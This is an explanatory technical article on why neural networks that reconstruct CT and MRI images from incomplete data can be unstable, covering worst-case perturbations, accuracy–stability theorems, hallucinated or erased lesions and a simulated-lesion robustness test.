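# Adversarial robustness of medical image reconstruction: limited-angle CT, accelerated MRI and robust training

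## How CT and MRI images are reconstructed from incomplete data

Image reconstruction is the calculation that turns raw data from a computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner into a picture of the body. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many directions and measures how much of each ray passes through. An MRI scanner records radio-frequency signals from tissue in a magnetic field. Classical formulas recover the picture well when the data are complete. Hospitals often want to collect less data to shorten scans or reduce radiation, and since about 2016 researchers have trained neural networks to make up for what is missing.

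A reconstruction method is adversarially robust if no small change in the measured data can cause a large or medically misleading change in the image. Neural networks can fail in two ways that matter to a patient, by omitting a lesion that is present in the data or by adding a realistic structure that the patient does not have.

### The measurement model

One equation describes both scanners:

$$y = Ax + e$$

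In the model $y = Ax + e$, $x$ is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ holds the measurements. The operator $A$ gives what a perfect scanner would record from $x$, and $e$ is noise. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) uses this model for both CT and MRI, with fewer measured values than pixels. Many different images then fit the same measurements, so any method that returns a single image has to choose among them using assumptions that don't come from the scan.

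In CT, $A$ is the Radon transform, which adds up the X-ray attenuation of the tissue along straight lines. The sums along all parallel lines at one angle form a projection, and the projections from all angles form the sinogram. The two-dimensional Fourier transform breaks an image into coarse and fine wave patterns, called spatial frequencies. The Fourier transform of a projection equals the image's two-dimensional transform along one line through the origin, so each new angle supplies one more line of the frequency plane.

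An MRI scanner samples the frequency plane directly, usually along parallel lines, and MRI researchers call this plane k-space. Its centre carries the broad brightness and contrast of the image, and its outer parts carry edges and fine texture. Modern scanners have several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. Coil $i$ records

$$y_i = M\mathcal{F}(S_i x) + e_i$$

where $S_i$ is the coil's sensitivity map, $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform and $M$ a mask that keeps only the samples the scanner takes. The operator $A$ in MRI is these three steps one after the other.

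### What scanners leave out

*Data Consistent CT Reconstruction from Insufficient Data with Learned Prior Images* (Huang, Preuhs and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions for a complete CT scan. The detector must be wide enough to cover the patient, the angles must span at least 180° plus the opening angle of the X-ray fan, and the steps between angles must be small. In limited-angle tomography, the span is too short. This happens, for instance, when other equipment blocks the rotation of a C-arm (an X-ray source and detector on a C-shaped mount that surgeons use during operations). Breast tomosynthesis also covers a limited range of angles, and *Applications of microlocal analysis to inverse problems* (2019) gives dental scans and airport luggage scanners as further examples. Operators may also choose to take fewer views, to lower the dose or to finish before the patient moves.

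In limited-angle CT, an edge is easy to reconstruct if some measured ray is tangent to it, and hard to reconstruct otherwise. Wang and Zhong (2024) restate this rule, which comes from the mathematician Quinto, in *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography*. Suppose a round organ is scanned with rays that cover 120°, up to 60° either side of vertical. The left and right sides of the organ run vertically, parallel to some of the measured rays, so they come out sharp. The top and bottom run horizontally, and no measured ray does, so they blur and the organ looks stretched. Streaks also appear along lines tangent to the organ's outline and parallel to the first or last measured rays. In the frequency plane, this scan misses a double wedge of 60° out of 180°, or a third of the plane. Wang and Zhong point out that, in theory, the other two thirds still determine the image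 uniquely. However, no stable formula exists for recovering the missing third, so even slight noise ruins the calculation.

MRI is slow because the scanner collects k-space one line after another. An examination can easily exceed 30 minutes (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018, *fastMRI*). Leaving out the outer lines would save time but blur the image, so accelerated MRI skips lines across the whole of k-space. The acceleration factor is the number of samples in a full scan divided by the number collected. At 4×, the scanner collects about 80 of 320 lines. The gaps cause aliasing. Collecting only every fourth line produces four overlapping, shifted copies of the image, while random gaps spread the error into something closer to noise. Several coils help to separate the copies because each coil weights them differently. In principle, 15 coils would allow a 15-fold speed-up, but the separation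 amplifies noise, and Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical factor at two to three.

### From direct formulas to neural networks

Filtered back-projection (FBP) is the standard direct formula for CT. It multiplies the Fourier transform of each projection by the absolute frequency $|\omega|$, which corrects for the crowding of spokes near the centre of the frequency plane. It then smears each filtered projection back across the image along its rays and adds up the results. With limited-angle data, FBP adds up only the measured angles, which causes the distortions described above. The equivalent in MRI is zero-filling, which puts zeros where k-space samples are missing and applies the inverse Fourier transform.

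Neither formula contains any knowledge of what bodies look like. *LoDoPaB-CT*, a paper that introduced a benchmark for low-dose CT, puts the general point well: the higher the noise or the undersampling, the more prior knowledge a method needs. Total variation (TV) is a classical way to supply some. It looks for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax-y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

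The first term measures data consistency, the agreement between the measurements the image would produce and those the scanner recorded. The second adds up the brightness jumps between neighbouring pixels, so TV tends to produce images made of smooth patches with few edges. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and a large $\lambda$ removes fine texture along with streaks and noise. Some limited-angle versions vary the penalty on jumps by direction to suit the missing angles. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Visible Singularities Guided Correlation Network for Limited-Angle CT Reconstruction* that this makes them slower and harder to tune.

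A neural network learns its prior knowledge from example images. The simplest design starts from an FBP or zero-filled image and cleans it up with a U-Net. This is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in steps and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Zbontar and colleagues trained a U-Net to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and an image from a complete scan. Huang and colleagues trained theirs to predict the artefacts, which they then subtracted from the FBP image. Both designs use the measurements only to make the initial image, and no later step forces the output to agree with them.

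Wang and Zhong tested such a U-Net on pictures of random ellipses with 60°, 80° or 100° of the 180° missing. It removed almost all the streaks and restored some edges that no measured ray was tangent to. It did poorly on several thin ellipses whose outlines lay mostly in the missing directions. When they gave the network a single disc and enlarged it, the artefacts came back. Their theory accounts for both results. How far into the missing wedge a network can recover edges depends on the set of images it is meant for, and a large disc lies outside the set for which the theory guarantees stability.

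Unrolled networks bring the measurements back in at every step. Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, built an early one for MRI. Each of its layers computes

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \eta^t A^*(Ax^t - y) + \mathrm{CNN}(x^t)$$

The middle term adjusts the current image to reduce the mismatch between the measurements it would produce and the actual measurements. The learned step size $\eta^t$ scales this adjustment, and $A^*$ maps the mismatch from k-space back to the image. The last term is a correction from a small convolutional network.

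*End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the E2E-VarNet, which differs from the earlier variational network in three ways: it performs the update in k-space, uses U-Nets for the correction, and estimates the coil sensitivity maps inside the network from the central k-space lines. It has 12 update steps and about 30 million parameters. The network compares its estimate with the measurements only at the k-space positions that the scanner sampled. The learned correction supplies everything at the other positions, so an unrolled network still makes up the missing data, although the measurements constrain it more than they constrain a plain U-Net.

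Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a realistic image through many small denoising steps. To reconstruct a scan, a program alternates these steps with corrections that bring the image closer to the measurements. Because the process starts from random noise, repeated runs can produce different images from the same scan.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers usually compare a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with a reference image $x$ from a complete scan. The normalised mean square error (NMSE) is the squared error as a share of the image's total squared brightness:

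$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

Lower is better. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean square error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale relative to the brightest value in the reference, and higher is better:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\max(x)^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows, 7 × 7 pixels in the fastMRI work, and averages the results over the image. For one window it equals

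$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_{\hat{x}}\mu_x + c_1)(2\sigma_{\hat{x}x} + c_2)}{(\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+\mu_x^2+c_1)(\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+\sigma_x^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{\hat{x}x}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero. Identical windows score 1.

The networks performed far better than TV on these measures. The scores below are for multi-coil knee scans. Zbontar and colleagues reported the first two rows, and the third is from Sriram and colleagues, who also trained on the validation scans.

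| Method | NMSE, 4× | SSIM, 4× | NMSE, 8× | SSIM, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.0503 | 0.628 | 0.0760 | 0.593 |
| U-Net | 0.0106 | 0.904 | 0.0171 | 0.858 |
| E2E-VarNet | 0.005 | 0.930 | 0.009 | 0.890 |

The U-Net in the table has 214 million parameters, about seven times as many as E2E-VarNet. It does not use the coil sensitivities, which probably explains much of the gap.

NMSE and PSNR barely change when a small lesion is lost. A fastMRI knee image has 320 × 320 = 102,400 pixels, each 0.5 mm wide, so a lesion of 10 pixels covers 2.5 mm². Suppose a network erases the lesion, and the resulting error in each of its pixels is as large as the root-mean-square brightness of the image, which would be a strong contrast. The slice's NMSE would rise by 10/102,400, or about 0.0001, from the U-Net's ordinary 0.0106, and its PSNR would fall by 0.04 decibels. Zbontar and colleagues compute both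 scores over a whole volume of about 36 slices, so the effect would be about 36 times smaller still if the lesion shows on only one slice.

SSIM is barely more sensitive to small lesions. A lesion measuring 2 × 5 pixels touches 88 of the 98,596 possible window positions. Even if the similarity dropped from 1 to 0 in all 88, the average for the slice would fall by only 0.0009. A network could therefore erase such a lesion from every slice of the test set and lose less SSIM than the 0.001 by which E2E-VarNet led the 4× knee leaderboard.

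The people who built these benchmarks knew that global scores do not necessarily capture the detail that matters. Zbontar and colleagues said so in 2018 and called for studies with radiologists, and Sriram and colleagues asked for rigorous clinical validation before anyone used such reconstruction networks on patients. Buğday and colleagues later found that the same scores also miss false details that an attack inserts.

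### The fastMRI and AAPM data

Most MRI experiments on robustness use fastMRI, a public collection from Facebook AI Research and the NYU School of Medicine. It contains complete raw k-space data from 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans. It also includes a single-coil version of the knee data, computed from the multi-coil recordings. Researchers simulate acceleration by deleting k-space lines, so every accelerated scan has an exact reference. The standard masks keep a central block (8% of the lines at 4× acceleration and 4% at 8×) plus other lines, chosen at random for knees and at regular intervals for brains. The simulation leaves out physical effects such as field distortions, which depend on the scanner and the sampling pattern, and Zbontar and colleagues left the move from their benchmark to clinical use as an open problem.

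The original release did not mark where the lesions were. For *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had a radiologist draw boxes around cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow lesions, and cysts, in more than 500 knee scans. Zhao, Yaman and colleagues (2022) published a larger set in *fastMRI+, Clinical pathology annotations for knee and brain*, with 16,154 boxes in 22 categories on 1,172 knee scans and 7,570 boxes in 30 categories on 1,001 brain scans. Boxes are counted per slice, so the 5,658 boxes for meniscus tears come from 663 patients. One radiologist marked all the knees and another all the brains, each from a single viewing plane, and nobody has measured how closely a second reader would agree. The boxes are good enough to show which regions a network should preserve, but they are weak as a diagnostic gold standard.

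Raw data for other body parts have followed. *FastMRI Prostate* added scans of 312 patients in May 2023, with labels for the likelihood of cancer. *MosaicMRI* (2026) is a benchmark of raw musculoskeletal scans.

The usual CT datasets are much smaller. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) and the Mayo Clinic ran a Low Dose CT Grand Challenge, whose public data contain paired normal-dose and low-dose images from ten patients. Ten patients yield thousands of slices, and *Noise suppression in photon-counting computed tomography using unsupervised Poisson flow generative models* drew 4,800 training slices from eight of them. But slices from only eight people give a network few kinds of disease to train on. *Limited View Tomographic Reconstruction Using a Cascaded Residual Dense Spatial-Channel Attention Network* took 3,397 lesion-free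 slices from the AAPM scans and had to take images with lesions from a second collection, DeepLesion. Like many limited-angle experiments, it simulated the X-ray projections from finished images, so its measurements follow the mathematical model more closely than a real scanner's would. The Mayo Clinic has since released a larger set of low-dose images and projections through The Cancer Imaging Archive.

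### Adversarial perturbations

Write $f$ for a reconstruction method, so that $f(y)$ is the image it returns for the measurements $y$. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input that does the most damage to the output:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \|f(y+\delta) - x\|$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, for example at most 1% of the size of $y$. Because a neural network is differentiable, a computer can calculate how to change each measurement to increase the error, take a small step in that direction and repeat. Other versions of the search maximize a specific kind of harm, such as a false line, instead of the overall error, or restrict $\delta$ to small structures in the image.

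The idea of searching for worst-case inputs comes from security research on image classifiers, where an attacker wants to fool the system. Calivá and colleagues accept that malicious attacks hardly occur in hospitals, although they cite a concern about insurance fraud. They argue for the method because ordinary testing measures a network's average performance, and disease is often the exception in the data. A worst-case search directly finds inputs on which the network fails, including ones that a test set of a few hundred patients would never contain.

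Worst-case perturbations are found by searching for the most harmful change, whereas random noise spreads over all directions at once. The noise's component in any one harmful direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its total size, where $n$ is the number of measured values. For a single-coil scan at 4× acceleration with 25,600 samples, that is 1/160. The damage from a worst-case perturbation may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of everyday noise of the same strength. But many scanner errors, such as those from patient motion or a slightly wrong coil map, change thousands of measurements in a coordinated way, as does unusual anatomy. The worst case marks how bad such errors could get within the chosen limit. A search may underestimate it by stopping before it finds the most harmful change, so surviving a weak search does not show that a network is safe.

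## Why an accurate reconstruction network can be unstable

A reconstruction method is unstable if a small change in the measurements can cause a large change in the image. Accuracy and stability conflict when the scan records almost no trace of a feature. A method that correctly shows whether a patient has the feature must respond strongly to a very weak signal, so it responds just as strongly to any measurement error that resembles the signal.

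### The accuracy–stability inequality

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a method $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify a change in its input. For all measurements $y$ and $y'$, therefore,

$$\|f(y)-f(y')\| \le L\,\|y-y'\|$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two images, for instance the same slice without and with a lesion. Suppose that $f$ reconstructs both from noise-free measurements with an error of at most $\delta$. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ cannot exceed the length of a detour through the two reconstructions:

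$$\|x-x'\| \le \|x-f(Ax)\| + \|f(Ax)-f(Ax')\| + \|f(Ax')-x'\|$$

The first and last terms are at most $\delta$, and the middle term is at most $L\,\|A(x-x')\|$. Rearranging gives

$$L \ge \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\delta}{\|A(x-x')\|}$$

The derivation makes no use of neural networks, so the inequality holds for every reconstruction method.

Suppose a lesion has norm 1 and leaves a trace of norm 0.01 in the measurements. A method that reconstructs the slice to within 0.1, both with and without the lesion, has a Lipschitz constant of at least (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. Limiting the constant to a lower value raises the smallest error that the method can achieve on both images:

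| Limit on $L$ | Smallest possible $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

At $L = 10$, the two reconstructions differ by at most 0.1, although the true images differ by 1. The method could show 55% of the lesion in the patient who has it and 45% in the patient who doesn't. If it reconstructs the healthy slice perfectly, it can show at most 10% of the lesion in the diseased one.

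The harmful perturbation is the lesion's contribution to the measurements, $e = A(x'-x)$, which has norm 0.01. Adding $e$ to the healthy slice's measurements gives exactly those of the diseased slice, so a method that shows the lesion in the diseased slice also shows it in the perturbed healthy one. Subtracting $e$ from the diseased slice's measurements gives those of the healthy slice, which erases the lesion.

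### A four-pixel example

Any row of four pixels is a weighted sum of four patterns of norm 1. One is uniform, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, two are coarse waves, (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, and the last alternates from pixel to pixel, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. A hypothetical scanner records the weights of the uniform and coarse patterns at full strength but the weight of the alternating pattern at a hundredth of its strength. The healthy row (2, 2, 2, 2) gives the measurements (4, 0, 0, 0). Adding the alternating pattern gives the row (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5) and the measurements (4, 0, 0, 0.01).

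The exact inverse multiplies the last measurement by 100. It reconstructs both rows perfectly, but an error of 0.01 in that measurement adds the whole pattern to a healthy row. A method that ignores the last measurement has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and never reconstructs the pattern. Checking the output against the measurements does not reliably tell the two rows apart, because each row agrees with the other's measurements to within 0.01.

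An operator's singular values are the strengths with which it records such a set of independent patterns, here 1, 1, 1 and 0.01. An operator is ill-conditioned if some singular values are tiny compared with the largest. A pattern with a singular value of zero belongs to the null space, the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged, so no method can detect it.

Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, proved nearly the same inequality for ill-conditioned problems with at least as many measurements as pixels. They also bounded the noise level up to which a method can avoid amplifying noise. If every array of pixel values counts as a possible image, a method with worst-case error $\delta$ can avoid amplification only up to a level of

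$$\frac{2\delta\sigma}{1-\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value and lies below 1. In the four-pixel example with $\delta = 0.1$, this level is about 0.002. Evangelista and colleagues tested their ideas on image deblurring, so their experiments give no figures for CT or MRI.

Real images have structure, and prior knowledge of that structure can remove the conflict. Suppose the alternating pattern only ever occurs in rows that are also 0.2 brighter in every pixel. The method then has to distinguish (2, 2, 2, 2) from (2.7, 1.7, 2.7, 1.7). Their measurements differ by 0.4, and for $\delta = 0.1$ the smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops from 80 to about 2.2. A network that has learned this connection can add the pattern whenever the row is bright, without being very sensitive to noise. However, it will also wrongly add the pattern to rows that are bright for some other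 reason.

Many lesions also leave much more than a hundredth of their norm in the data. In single-coil MRI, a bright spot one pixel wide contributes equally to every point of k-space. A 4× scan records a quarter of those points and thus half of the spot's norm, so for $\delta = 0.1$ the inequality only requires $L \ge 1.6$. Combinations of features are harder to recover. If a scanner records only every second line of k-space, moving a lesion by half the field of view, at right angles to those lines, leaves the recorded values unchanged. Real scans also record a block of central lines and use several coils, so the recorded values differ between the two positions, though sometimes only slightly.

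### The troublesome-kernel theorems

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) developed this conflict into a set of theorems in *The troublesome kernel*, where "kernel" is another name for the null space. The paper first appeared in January 2020 and reached its third version in December 2023, and SIAM Review later accepted it after peer review. It gives the example of a 256 × 256 image at 4× acceleration. The image has 65,536 unknown values and the scan supplies 16,384 measurements, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

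Their theorem on detail transfer starts from a single image that the method reconstructs well. Let $d$ be a detail whose trace in the measurements has norm at most $\delta$, and suppose that $f$, with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, reconstructs $x + d$ to within $\delta$. If $f$ is then given the measurements of $x$, the image without the detail, with noise of norm at most $\delta$, its output lies within $(1+2L)\delta$ of $x + d$. For $L = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a detail of norm 1, the output is within 0.21 of the wrong image. The method is fairly stable, yet its output contains a hallucination, a realistic structure that is not in the patient. By the same argument, a method that reconstructs the healthy image very well erases the detail from a patient who has it.

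Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image from 5× accelerated MRI measurements. The image contained two artificial marks: a Mickey Mouse shape that lay in the null space and a thumb that left a strong trace in the measurements. When they gave the network the measurements of the unmarked brain, its reconstruction contained the Mickey Mouse shape but not the thumb. In a CT version with 50 evenly spaced angles, a network trained on a slice with the word "SIAM" written into it added the word to the clean slice. They had designed the Mickey Mouse shape and the word to leave little or no trace, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't indicate how often it affects real lesions. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that detail transfer can occur only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements.

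Good results on a test set do not rule out such errors. Gottschling and colleagues prove that any finite set of images on which a method performs well, even the training and test images together, is contained in infinitely many larger classes where the method gets a nearly invisible detail wrong on almost all the remaining images. They construct these classes by adding multiples of the detail to one of the original images, so the proof doesn't show that brain scans form such a class. The theorem also gives an algorithm that avoids these errors on the same classes by using a description of the class that includes the detail. Low error on examples is therefore not enough, and a method also needs information about which images can occur.

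Their instability theorem applies to any continuous method. Suppose $f$ reconstructs $x$ to within $\eta$, and from the measurements of a second image $x'$ it returns something within $\eta$ of an image $x''$. If the measurements of $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $\eta$, the Lipschitz constant of $f$ near $Ax$ is at least

$$\frac{\|x-x''\|-2\eta}{\eta}$$

When $x'' = x'$, the method reconstructs both images accurately, and the theorem gives the inequality derived above, with $\eta$ as the limit on both the error and the trace. The theorem also covers a method that reconstructs $x$ well but a very similar image badly. Such a method is unstable even if the scan clearly records the difference between the two images.

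Gottschling and colleagues showed the trade-off between accuracy and stability by training three networks on the same images, with about 17% of the Fourier samples. The training measurements had no noise for the first network, a little for the second and a lot for the third. Networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate. The researchers point out that the best compromise is difficult to find, and that adding noise is only one way to trade accuracy for stability.

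Ordinary training may also have the wrong objective. If two images have identical measurements, the reconstruction with the smallest worst-case error is the image halfway between them, which is off by half the distance between them, whichever is correct. If only one is in the training set, training drives the network towards that image, and its error on the other is the full distance. Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that, for some classes of images, no method with a suitably limited Lipschitz constant can both have a small error on the training examples and be optimal in the worst case. Their notion of optimality assumes that the patient with the largest error matters most. A method that minimises the average error would favour the more common of the two images.

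### What the theorems imply about ordinary noise

If a perturbation $e$ produces a false lesion, slightly different perturbations produce almost the same one, because the method is continuous. These perturbations fill a small ball around $e$ in the space of possible measurement errors. Gaussian noise can take any value in that space, so it has a positive probability of landing in the ball. Gottschling and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that instabilities and hallucinations "are not rare events".

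A positive probability can still be negligible. For example, if 100 measurements have independent Gaussian noise, the probability that the noise lands in any given ball with half the noise's typical norm as its radius is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Real scans contain many thousands of measurements, so the probability for a ball of the same relative size is even lower.

However, the full set of harmful perturbations may be much larger than the ball. In the four-pixel example, only the error in the last measurement matters. If that error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, the exact inverse adds the full pattern or more about 16% of the time, compared with about three times in ten million if the standard deviation is 0.002. The theorem is consistent with both cases, so the risk for a particular network and scanner has to be measured.

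Gottschling and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise with a small mean can cause harm with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Noise centred tightly on a harmful perturbation is one example. A nonzero mean describes a systematic error, such as a calibration fault, whereas the usual model of scanner noise has a mean of zero. They acknowledge that the theorem does not specify the variance of the noise. A further theorem, for MRI-like sampling, covers noise whose variance shrinks as the number of measurements grows. In that theorem, the probability of harm tends to 1 provided that the mean lies close to a harmful perturbation, and the assumptions rule out a mean of zero.

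Their experiments include one example of each kind of noise. Zero-mean Gaussian noise caused DeepMRI-net, which reconstructs from 33% of the data, to remove a feature from the image. For AUTOMAP, which used 60% of the data, they derived the mean of the noise from worst-case perturbations of a different image, and obvious artefacts appeared. The DeepMRI-net result shows that ordinary noise can erase a feature, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

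### Visible and invisible edges in limited-angle CT

In limited-angle CT, mathematicians call an edge visible if some measured ray is tangent to it and invisible otherwise. In the 120° scan centred on the vertical, the top and bottom edges of an organ are invisible. In the frequency plane, an edge contributes mainly along the direction perpendicular to it, and it is visible if the scan measures that direction. According to Quinto's theorem, as Wang and Zhong state it, FBP keeps every visible edge sharp and smooths every invisible one.

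The Fourier transform of an object of finite size is analytic, so its values in one region determine its values everywhere. In theory, the measured directions therefore determine the rest of the frequency plane. But different objects can have almost identical Fourier transforms in the measured region.

A patch of horizontal stripes shows how severe the problem is. The stripes repeat every 10 mm and fade from the centre of the patch, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm. In the frequency plane, the patch forms two blurred spots on the vertical axis, in the middle of the missing wedge. Only their outer edges, with about 0.3% of the pattern's norm, reach the measured directions. If the stripes repeat every 5 mm instead, the spots lie twice as far from the centre of the plane, and the measured part falls below a billionth of the norm. With measurements weighted equally over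 the frequency plane, a method that reconstructs images with and without a patch of norm 1, each to within $\delta = 0.1$, would need a Lipschitz constant of about 270 for the wider stripes and a billion for the narrower ones.

The measured part shrinks faster than any power of the stripe width, so mathematicians call the problem severely ill-posed. Wang and Zhong cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion from the singular values. They also note that no general stability estimate exists, however heavily the norm used to measure data errors penalises rapid changes.

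A round nodule is not affected in this way because its frequency content is the same in all directions. A 120° scan therefore records two-thirds of its squared norm and about 82% of its norm, and the inequality requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 1 for $\delta = 0.1$. A thin horizontal layer gives the network far less information because nearly all of its edges are invisible.

### What Wang and Zhong proved about learned methods

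Wang and Zhong ask why trained networks can recover some invisible edges. They first prove that recovering the measured part of the frequency plane is stable. In a norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ that gives less weight to high frequencies, the measured part of the image is no larger than the measurements.

They then widen the measured range by a small angle $\epsilon$ on each side. Let $P_\epsilon x$ be the part of the image within the widened range. Their main theorem concerns images for which this part is not too small compared with the whole:

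$$\|x\| \le N\,\|P_\epsilon x\|_*$$

For any fixed $N$, they show that a small enough $\epsilon$ exists such that every image meeting this condition satisfies

$$\|P_\epsilon x\|_* \le 2\,\|Ax\|$$

In their interpretation, a suitable set of training images allows a network of any design to recover edges beyond the visible range. They add that, for some sets of images, the recovery could extend to the whole frequency plane.

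The proof covers only a very small extension. It requires $2N(\pi\epsilon)^{1/4} < 1/2$, and Wang and Zhong estimate $N = 1.2$ for their test images of random ellipses, which limits $\epsilon$ to about 0.03°. A scan with 60° missing needs an extension of 30° on each side. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far from the best possible, and Wang and Zhong's numerical check on the ellipses suggested that the actual stability constants were fairly small.

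A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds individual images, whereas stability concerns the difference between two images. For example, the four-pixel rows (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5) both consist mostly of the well-measured uniform pattern, so each has a norm less than twice that of its measurements. Their difference is the alternating pattern, which has norm 1 but a trace of only 0.01. Wang and Zhong conclude that choosing the image in their set that best fits the data gives a stable reconstruction. This would follow if the difference between any two images in the set also met their condition, but they do not assume that it does.

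The theorem also does not explain the artefacts that appeared when they enlarged a single disc. They say that a large disc violates the condition, but in their own calculation the left side of the condition grows in proportion to the radius $a$ and the right side in proportion to $a^{3/2}$, so larger discs satisfy it more easily. The network may instead have failed because the image was unlike its training examples.

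Their U-Net experiments still support the weaker claim that learned methods can recover some invisible edges. The same network, trained only on ellipses, also restored edges beyond the visible range in a picture of two squares and in a real CT slice from the AAPM data. They stopped training early to prevent overfitting and do not claim that every trained network would perform as well.

### Other proposed causes of instability

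Another explanation is that noise grows as it passes through the layers of a network. If each of 20 layers can magnify a change by a factor of 1.2, the whole network can magnify it by up to 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The actual growth may be smaller, because the next layer may suppress the change that one layer magnifies most. Instability also does not require many layers. The exact inverse of the four-pixel scanner is a single linear step, and it magnifies some errors 100 times. Growth through layers can describe how a particular network comes to have a large Lipschitz constant. Forcing every layer to magnify less would reduce the constant, but the inequality then sets a minimum error on features with a faint trace.

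The U-Net's wide receptive field is a weaker candidate explanation for the instability. The receptive field is the region of the input that can influence one output pixel, and in a U-Net it covers much of the image. Limited-angle streaks run across the whole image, so a network needs a wide receptive field to remove them. This also allows an error in one place to affect the image in another, but it does not determine how strongly. For example, the average of 10,000 pixels depends on all of them, yet a perturbation of norm 1 changes it by at most 0.01. FBP also spreads every measured value across the image. Testing this explanation would require comparing networks that are equally accurate on the same scans and differ only in their receptive field.

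Scarce training data is a better supported explanation for instability, with some qualifications. Gottschling and colleagues stress that their theorems are not about overfitting, since they apply even to a method that performs excellently on every training and test image. More training data cannot add missing information to a scan's measurements. It can even increase instability if the new examples include pairs of different images with nearly the same measurements and the network learns to reconstruct both.

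A network trained on few patients may reconstruct one slice well and a slightly different one badly. Suppose two slices are almost the same and their measurements differ by 0.01, but the network returns images 0.5 apart. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. More varied training examples or a better training method could remove this error, because the missing measurements do not make it unavoidable.

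A simple calculation helps separate the two causes for a given network. Let $e$ be a harmful perturbation and $d = f(y+e) - f(y)$ the change it causes in the image. If $\|Ad\|$ is no larger than about $\|e\|$, the two reconstructions would produce nearly the same measurements, and the incomplete data are enough to explain the instability. If $\|Ad\|$ is much larger than $\|e\|$, at least one of the two reconstructions differs from its own measurements by at least $(\|Ad\|-\|e\|)/2$, so the network is failing to use information that the scan contains. The calculation requires only the network, the measurements and the operator $A$, not a reference image.

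## Testing a limited-angle CT network with noise and a simulated lesion

A lesion test adds a small artificial lesion to a patient's CT volume, simulates an incomplete scan and checks whether the network's reconstruction still shows the lesion as the measurements get worse. Huang, Würfl and colleagues reported an early test of this kind in *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2018. The test requires only a trained network, a CT simulator and scans from a patient not used in training, so it is easy to repeat on other networks.

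### Setting up the test

Huang and colleagues simulated a cone-beam scanner, which sends a cone of X-rays onto a flat detector, as a C-arm does. The source was 600 mm from the axis of rotation and 1,200 mm from the detector. The detector had 620 × 480 elements, each 1 mm wide. The scan covered 120° in steps of 1°. The cone-beam version of FBP, called FDK, turned the projections into slices of 256 × 256 pixels, each 1.25 mm wide. A U-Net then cleaned up the slices one at a time.

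Huang and colleagues trained the network on data from 17 patients in the AAPM challenge and tested it on an 18th. (The challenge's public set of paired images has only ten patients.) They took 13 slices from each training patient, 2 cm apart, for a total of 221. They trained the network for 150 passes through these slices to minimise the squared error, at first without noise in the measurements.

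The lesion was a cylinder with a radius of 3 mm, about five pixels across and covering about 18 pixels. Its contrast was 200 Hounsfield units (HU). On this scale air is −1,000 and water is 0, so the lesion's attenuation exceeded that of its surroundings by a fifth of the attenuation of water. Huang and colleagues added the lesion to the complete volume before simulating the projections, so it went through the same limited-angle distortions as the rest of the body. Pasting it into the finished FDK image would have skipped that step and made the test too easy. The lesion also lay in an area with many artefacts.

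As a control, they also reconstructed the slice without the lesion. A network can produce a bright spot where no lesion exists, so a spot counts as a detection only if it is missing from the control reconstruction.

### Results without noise

In the FDK image, the top and bottom of the body were badly distorted, streaks hid the heart, and many lung vessels were missing. The U-Net restored the outline, removed most of the streaks and brought back most of the vessels. The lesion was clearly visible.

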